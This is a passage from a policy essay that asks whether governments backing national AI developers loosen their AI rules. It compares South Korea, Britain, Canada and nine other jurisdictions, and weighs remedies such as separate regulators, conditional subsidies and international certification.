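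There is no evidence that Bae influenced the result. Lee reported that the ministry rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management, and the ministry had announced the weight of each part of the evaluation in advance. Naver, whose former AI chief Ha Jung-woo also joined the president's team in 2025, was eliminated in the first round. But Motif complained that the scoring formula cut its 16-point benchmark lead over LG to about four points (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry withheld each team's detailed scores, so outsiders can't check its judgement. They also won't be able to check its safety inspections if it keeps those equally private.

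The grace period is a poor tool for favouring a champion, since it spares every company, including foreign ones. Companies also had good reasons to want it. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, of which 212 concerned transparency duties such as labelling and 117 concerned whether a system counted as high-impact (Cho, 2026, *Gaps in interpretation across the AI Basic Act*, in Korean). A lawyer advising a bank would struggle to say whether its system was high-impact. In Kim (2026), *How far does high-impact AI extend?* (in Korean), the lawyer Kang Ji-won warns that a lender could build its own AI to screen loan applicants, then argue that it provides loans, not AI. It might then conclude that it needn't tell applicants about the AI, which would give them less chance to challenge a refusal.

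South Korea also provides the best evidence so far of one government relaxing AI rules partly because another had. Seungmin Helen Lee says the EU's delays were one reason for the grace period, along with companies' requests for more time. Officials told reporters that they might extend it depending on international standards and market conditions. The timing weakens this evidence, because the ministry raised the idea of a grace period on 8 September 2025, two months before the European Commission proposed its own delay, though European companies had been asking for a delay since July. Europe's example probably helped the ministry defend a plan it already had.

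The government has not changed course since. In November 2026 a presidential committee told ministries to clarify companies' existing AI duties before adding new ones, unless misuse of AI threatens people's lives or rights and existing law is inadequate (Kim, 2026, *AI legislation to start with existing laws*, in Korean). The country has no procedure for checking a model before release. Its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models by August but had not evaluated any Korean model before its launch, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026). Officials are rewriting the high-impact criteria and aim to finish in January, or by mid-2027 at the latest. Seoul Shinmun (2026, in Korean) reported this under a headline quoting them as having "no room to slow AI".

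### Four sponsors that dropped stricter plans

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 its government had not published a bill. In January 2025 the government accepted an action plan that called for national champions, and that summer it gave a new Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million. In between, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias. The change did not remove any legal duty, because developers had always submitted their models for testing voluntarily.

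Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have allowed fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. It lapsed on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament during a political crisis. A month earlier, the same government had announced its C$240 million for Cohere, so it was willing to both sponsor and regulate a developer. Evan Solomon, who became AI minister that May, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". Although the bill lapsed because of the political crisis, the government's decision not to hurry to revive it was a policy choice.

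Japan's industry ministry has subsidised computing for developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI since 2024. In February 2024, members of the ruling party proposed a law with penalties for developers of the most powerful models. The law parliament passed in May 2025 has no penalties. Under it, companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful cases and give advice. The law goes slightly further than Japan's earlier voluntary guidelines.

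On 1 March 2024, India's technology ministry told online platforms to get permission before offering under-tested AI models to the public. Start-up founders protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement on 15 March. Between those dates, the cabinet approved a mission worth about $1.25 billion to build up Indian AI. The government didn't choose Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up, to build a national model until April 2025, so it can't have dropped the requirement to protect a champion it had already picked. India later tightened its rules on AI-generated images and video, which platforms have had to label since February 2026.

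### The Gulf had little to loosen

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia sponsor AI more heavily than any of these countries, but neither had a general AI safety law to relax. The Emirates published a non-binding AI charter in 2024, and Saudi Arabia's data authority has voluntary ethics principles. The Saudi authority both promotes and oversees AI, but it has few binding rules to enforce.

Foreign governments have imposed some rules on the Gulf's champions instead. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible development. In November 2025 the United States approved exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. American officials mainly wanted to keep the technology from China, so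 these conditions do little to specify how safe the companies' models must be. Still, a supplier of scarce chips can set standards for how foreign companies operate without inspecting every laboratory.

### Brazil and Australia

Brazil's government funds AI, but the country has no frontier champion. In December 2024 its Senate passed a bill that would allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue. Before the vote, senators removed social media recommendation systems from the high-risk list, so companies won concessions. The lower house had not voted on it by the end of 2025.

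Australia has no champion to protect either, but it gave up its stricter plans. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises it on economic policy, recommended pausing them in August 2025, and that December the government's national AI plan relied on existing laws instead. The government did fund a new AI Safety Institute. Australia's approach therefore changed much as Britain's did.

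### Twelve governments compared

In the table, a rule counts as looser if the government weakened it, suspended enforcement or dropped a stricter plan. For Britain, Canada, Brazil and Australia, "after" means the end of 2025.

| Government | Sponsorship | Before | After | Direction | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Free computing power, planned shares | No AI law | Law in force, most fines and investigations suspended | Stricter on paper, looser in enforcement | Time to prepare |
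| Britain | Sovereign AI fund, computing | Promise of binding rules | No bill | Looser than promised | Growth |
| Canada | Grant and planned shares in Cohere | Bill with large fines | Bill lapsed | Looser than planned | Economic benefits |
| Japan | Subsidised computing | Voluntary guidelines, proposal with penalties | Law without penalties | Stricter than before, looser than proposed | Encouraging AI use |
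| India | Subsidised computing for chosen developers | Permission for under-tested models | No permission, labelling duty | Looser on release, stricter on labels | Innovation |
| UAE | Companies close to the state | No general AI law | Non-binding charter | Little change | Becoming an AI hub |
| Saudi Arabia | State-owned Humain | No general AI law | Voluntary principles | Little change | Becoming an AI hub |
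| Brazil | Broad funding, no frontier champion | No AI law | Strict bill in Congress | Stricter plans | Protecting rights |
| Australia | No champion | Proposed mandatory safeguards | Existing laws only | Looser than planned | Productivity |
| EU | French stake in Mistral, EU-backed fund | High-risk duties due in 2026 and 2027 | Duties postponed, frontier duties kept | Looser on high-risk uses | Late standards, competitiveness |
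| United States | Contracts, diplomatic support | Reporting duties for frontier models | Duties revoked, voluntary testing | Looser | Barriers to innovation |
| China | State money, protection from rivals | Strict 2023 draft | Milder final rules, later labelling duty | Looser than the draft, stricter than earlier law | Development and security |

By this generous count, nine of the twelve governments loosened something, including eight of the ten sponsors. Of the two without a champion, Australia loosened something and Brazil didn't. The difference between sponsors and non-sponsors could easily be chance. If sponsorship had no effect, there would be about a 45 per cent chance that two governments picked at random from the twelve would include at least one that hadn't loosened anything.

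### Rival explanations

Party politics explains the American repeal well, since the Republicans had promised it, but it is a poor explanation elsewhere. In Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia, the party whose government or members proposed stricter rules was still in power when those plans failed. South Korea's two main parties both voted for the AI Basic Act. It became law under a conservative government, and a liberal president's ministry is declining to enforce it.

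Fear of falling behind fits more of the cases. The South Korean government's *Korea AI Action Plan* (National AI Strategy Committee, 2026, in Korean) cites American and Chinese AI strategies as background, and its twelve priorities include both acquiring AI models and "AI regulatory innovation". Bae said before taking office that South Korea had to be third, close behind the United States and China, and had little time left. This explanation is hard to separate from sponsorship, because a government that fears falling behind will both fund a developer and spare it from rules, so ending the funding might not bring the rules back.

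Foreign companies also want lighter rules, and some of them are much larger than the champions. Under South Korea's decree, a foreign company needs a legal representative in the country only if it passes one of several thresholds, such as a million daily users or a trillion won in yearly revenue. A ministry trying to protect domestic developers would have had reason to burden foreign ones more. Amazon's cloud business has praised South Korea's guidance-first approach as a model for other countries (Shim, 2026, *AWS: Korea's AI Basic Act a reference for global regulation*, in Korean). OpenAI's *Economic Blueprint for Korea* (2025) describes a partnership with the same ministry. Neither source shows that foreign companies brought about the grace period, but they had no reason to oppose it.

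Trade pressure is most plausible as an explanation in Britain, where the Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. It came too late to explain the failure of Canada's bill, which lapsed two weeks before Trump took office. Brazil is the best counterexample. The United States put 50 per cent tariffs on many Brazilian goods in 2025 and opened a trade investigation that covered the country's digital rules, but the AI bill stayed before Brazil's Congress.

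Some of the abandoned rules were also bad. India's permission requirement left unclear which models it covered and how officials would judge them. Canada's bill left many of its central definitions to later regulations, and critics objected that its enforcer would sit inside the ministry that promoted the industry. A government that drops a rule because of such flaws should then write a better one, so its next step is evidence of its motives. South Korea will soon provide such evidence. If it publishes clear criteria for high-impact AI and then starts enforcing the Act, its officials were probably sincere about wanting to give companies time. If it extends the grace period even after publishing the criteria, confusion about the rules was not the main reason for the delay.

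### What a better comparison would need

No published statistical study appears to have tested whether sponsorship predicts looser AI rules. To test this, researchers would have to score the strictness and enforcement of each country's rules, preferably without knowing which countries had champions. Counting laws wouldn't be enough. Kim reports that South Korean lawmakers proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year parliament, but such a count gives a subsidy the same weight as a safety duty.

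Studies would also need far more countries. If 80 per cent of sponsors loosened their rules and 50 per cent of other governments did, a study would need about 40 countries in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. There may never be 40 sponsors with AI rules to loosen. Governments also copy one another, so 40 countries would provide less evidence than 40 independent cases. Comparing each country before and after it adopted a champion would control for fixed differences such as wealth or legal tradition, but not for a change in political mood that led to both the champion and the lighter rules.

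Comparing companies within one country avoids much of this, as it did for American power plants. South Korea's contest allows such a comparison. The August scores were so close that Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said no single part of the evaluation had decided the result, so LG, SK Telecom and Upstage may differ little from Motif apart from the sponsorship they kept. All four face the same law and the same ministry. Once the grace period ends, researchers could check whether the ministry inspects the three winners less often than Motif and the two teams that were eliminated in January, and punishes them less severely for the same violation. Six companies are too few for statistics, and the ministry would have to publish its enforcement decisions, but a clear pattern would be stronger evidence than anything in the table of twelve governments.

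## Can a government back a developer and still hold it to strict rules?

South Korea's science ministry gives chips to developers and will also decide whether to fine them. A government that wants to keep supporting a developer while regulating it strictly could give one of those jobs to another body or attach safety conditions to the support. It could also join other countries in shutting lax competitors out of their markets, or agree on minimum safety standards with its rivals. Governments have tried versions of all four approaches, though mostly in other industries.

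### Separate the funder from the regulator

An industry ministry could pay the developer while a separate agency, with its own budget and staff, inspects it. This would remove the dual mandate, since the inspectors would have no national AI project to protect and no colleagues whose programme would suffer from a fine. It would also weaken lobbying, because the people who check the champion's models would no longer attend its regular meetings about money.

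Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Japan made a similar change after Fukushima, and in 2012 it replaced the safety agency inside its industry ministry with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator required reactors to meet stricter standards before they could restart. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, Tsuruga 2, because an active fault might run beneath it. The government wanted more nuclear power at the time, so the refusal is good evidence that separation can work.

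AI regulators are rarely very separate from the parts of government that back developers. Canada, for example, set up its AI Safety Institute inside the industry department that finalised Cohere's 2025 grant.

The main objection to separating regulation from promotion is that the regulator still answers to the same government. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over safety from the Atomic Energy Commission, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Separation also doesn't reduce a cabinet's fear of falling behind other countries. The Federal Aviation Administration no longer had a duty to promote aviation when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX, but it still relied on Boeing's engineers. An AI regulator without its own experts would likewise depend on the developers it regulates, and developers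 can pay those experts far more.

### Conditions on money, chips and contracts

A government can pay a developer in stages and hold back each payment until the developer passes a safety test. It can also specify how the developer must use the support, which would reduce the danger that a moderate subsidy makes a race riskier.

If a developer in the earlier subsidy model with the high safety tax splits its computing evenly between performance and safety, doubling both amounts lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16 per cent. If the developer had to use 60 per cent of the doubled total for safety, its odds would instead rise by about 9 per cent from their original level.

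If a government funds computing on the condition that the developer use it for safety, the condition has to cover all of the developer's computing, not just the part the government pays for. Suppose the developer uses 50 units for performance and 50 for safety, and the government gives it another 100 for safety work only. The developer can move its own 50 safety units to performance and end up with 100 of each, as if the government had set no condition.

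Governments have so far attached weak conditions to their support for AI companies. The condition on Cohere's support sets no standard, and those on American export approvals for the Gulf's champions mostly concern security and reporting. Rules on government purchases have gone further. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies that by December they must stop using AI that affects people's safety or rights unless they had assessed its impact, tested it in realistic conditions and had it independently evaluated. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but still required tests and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI. These rules bind the agencies, but a supplier that wants the contract has to help them comply.

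*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting a company gather enough advanced chips for a frontier model only if it notifies the government before training, protects the model's weights, reports how it uses its data centres and shares safety test results. South Korea could easily set such conditions, since it already chooses who gets the state's chips. It could reserve places in its 2027 programme for developers that let the country's AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

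Cost is a weak reason to refuse safety testing. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) estimates that a good set of pre-release tests costs about $235,000, compared with an estimated $191 million to train Google's Gemini. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, which supported mandatory testing. Testing the AI agents of 2026 probably costs much more, but even at a hundred times the price, the tests would come to about 12 per cent of that training bill. The estimate leaves out the cost of a delayed release, which could be larger.

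The harder problem is that the government may not carry out its threat to withhold payment. If a champion fails a test, withholding the next payment delays the ministry's own project and embarrasses the minister who announced it. The ministry would find it harder to relent quietly if an outside body judged the test and published the result before the payment was due. A government's conditions can also weaken safety, as the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic could have done.

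### Certify countries, not companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose rules meet agreed minimum standards and whose regulators can enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. A champion would therefore gain less business if its own government loosened the rules.

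In the game between Norland and Sudland, a government that loosened alone got 6 instead of 5, because its champion took business worth 2 from the other country's champion. Suppose half of that business is in certified countries, so the import ban cuts it to 1, and that Norland also loses 2 from its existing sales in those countries and its supply of chips.

| Norland's rules | Sudland's rules | Payoffs without certification (Norland, Sudland) | Payoffs with certification (Norland, Sudland) |
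|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Lax | Strict | 6, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Strict | Lax | 0, 6 | 1, 3 |
| Lax | Lax | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Norland now gets only 3 from loosening alone, so it prefers to stay strict if Sudland does. To choose strict rules, it needs to think only that Sudland is more likely than not to stay strict, which is the same level of trust it needs in the game without champions.

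The result depends on the size of the certified market. If only a tenth of the extra business were in that market and the other losses came to 0.2, Norland would still get 5.6 from being the only one to loosen its rules. Certification also can't help if both governments are already lax, because they then have no certified market to lose. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and let others join.

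Governments often leave others to enforce a trade ban because they would lose business by doing it themselves. Trager and colleagues would discourage this by making enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from uncertified countries could lose its own certificate. But if one or two of the largest markets left the scheme, other countries might drop their bans to keep trading with them.

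Trager and colleagues suggest licensing any model trained with more than 10^24 operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips, though they expected to adjust the training threshold over time. That threshold is a hundredth of the one in South Korea's draft decree, and a team in the Korean contest would reach it in less than two weeks. Certification could therefore bind champions that are too far behind the frontier to fall under their own country's strictest rules.

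Aviation suggests that a government can back a company and still regulate it strictly when other countries penalise weak oversight. In 2015 the United Nations' aviation organisation found serious weaknesses in Thailand's safety oversight. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded the country's safety rating. The Thai government owned just over half of Thai Airways, so it lost money when the airline couldn't expand, which probably gave it a reason to tighten its rules. In October 2015 it replaced its aviation department, which had both run airports and regulated safety, with a separate regulator. The UN body withdrew its warning in 2017.

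AI would be harder to certify. Airport officials can see which country an aircraft comes from, but customs officers can't easily tell which model helped to design a product. International inspectors might also learn a developer's secrets, so Trager and colleagues would leave inspections of the most advanced companies to each company's home regulator. That would keep the regulator most likely to be lenient in charge, although the international body would assess that regulator's performance.

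The biggest objection is that powerful countries disagree. Countries with nuclear weapons shared an interest in stopping others from getting them, but Trager and colleagues see less common ground on AI. A group of countries without the United States would have to give up many of the best models or exempt them. Excluding American models would be easier if the group had good developers of its own, so backing them could help governments enforce strict standards against foreign companies.

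### Agree an international minimum

A common minimum safety standard would reduce governments' fear that rivals will loosen their rules first, if each government could check that the others were complying. The closest thing to such a standard for frontier AI is a set of promises by companies.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company can't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. The research group METR tracks who has published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed this position in late 2025:

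| Signatories | Published a framework | Had not, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM (in part), Inflection |
| Others | Cohere, G42, Naver | 01.AI, Minimax, Mistral, Samsung (in part), Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Nine of the eleven American-owned companies had published a framework, compared with three of the other nine. State backing doesn't explain the difference. Among companies that have had government support, Cohere, G42 and Naver published frameworks, while Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute did not.

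Publishing a framework also requires little of a company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. Scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Companies also kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. A study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. The Seoul promises have since gained some legal force, but it came from California and the EU, which now require safety frameworks from the largest developers.

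Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and data centres directly. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that didn't meet the agency's standards couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies. The agency would both promote and police AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear energy. That dual role is less worrying in an international body with no national developer to protect.

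The plan works only if countries that comply can buy the chips. The United States limits sales of its best chips to China regardless of China's safety rules, and tightened the limits on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China would gain little by accepting inspections on those terms, and it is building its own chips.

The US and Chinese governments have at least started to talk. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue it and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that they also planned to share methods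 of testing models. But a week before the end of the Shenzhen summit, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still raised both questions on 17 November.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what these would be. The same day, he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about military use, describing an agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*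 (2026).

None of these agreements requires a developer to do anything before it releases a model. The incident channel could still change what each government believes. For example, a warning that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model might persuade American officials that leading in AI doesn't make a country safe.

### The case for more control

Some argue that a government can make a developer safer by getting more involved. As a shareholder with enough votes, it can replace managers, see internal test results and stop the company from using a dangerous model in its own laboratories. An outside regulator may not know that the model exists. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train frontier models at a few highly secure sites, and thinks it could be safer than a project run by a large technology company or a single country.

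A well-funded leader can also be careful, as the developer that gets a very large subsidy is in the subsidy model. Anthropic showed some of this caution when it delayed training its next model.

Strict rules might even help a champion win customers. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) argues that Americans won't use AI they don't trust. In surveys Dorsey cites, 39 per cent of Americans saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83 per cent of Chinese people, and 81 per cent of Americans said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its use. But people don't always act on what they tell pollsters, and hundreds of millions started using chatbots before such laws existed.

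A government that controls a developer may not want to use that control for safety. The US government owned Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and could have ordered any precaution it liked, but it put production first for decades. The push for safety came from a different part of the government. The FBI and the EPA raided the plant in June 1989, and in 1992 Rockwell, the contractor that had run it, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

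A lead doesn't guarantee caution either, since Trump gave America's lead as a reason to refuse a slowdown.

Most governments that back a developer have little control over it. Canada's planned 4 per cent stake in Cohere would not let it outvote other shareholders. A government can gain more control through a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. The United States took one in US Steel in June 2025, with vetoes over matters such as moving the headquarters or sending jobs abroad. A golden share could also let a government block the release of an AI model that had failed an independent test. The veto would be more useful if a separate safety regulator held it, rather than the minister who had promised to build a champion.
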